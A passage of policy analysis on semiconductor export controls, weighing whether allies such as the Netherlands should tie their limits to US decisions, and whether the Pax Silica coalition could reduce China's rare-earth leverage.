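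Allies could protect themselves by tying their controls to Washington's. The Netherlands could, for instance, set its limits on a certain machine to end 60 days after the United States lifts the equivalent limits. Dutch companies would then not face a stricter rule than their American competitors for long. Washington would also have to think harder before making a concession, because its allies' controls would end too. But one hasty deal could end the whole restriction, including parts that the allies still thought necessary.

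Pax Silica could eventually make such deals less tempting. China's control of rare earths helped it get the Affiliates Rule suspended, and a coalition with its own supply would be harder to pressure. But the Atlantic Council doubts that Australia and India alone can meet the group's mineral needs, and new mines and refineries take years to build, so the suspensions will run out long before they are ready.
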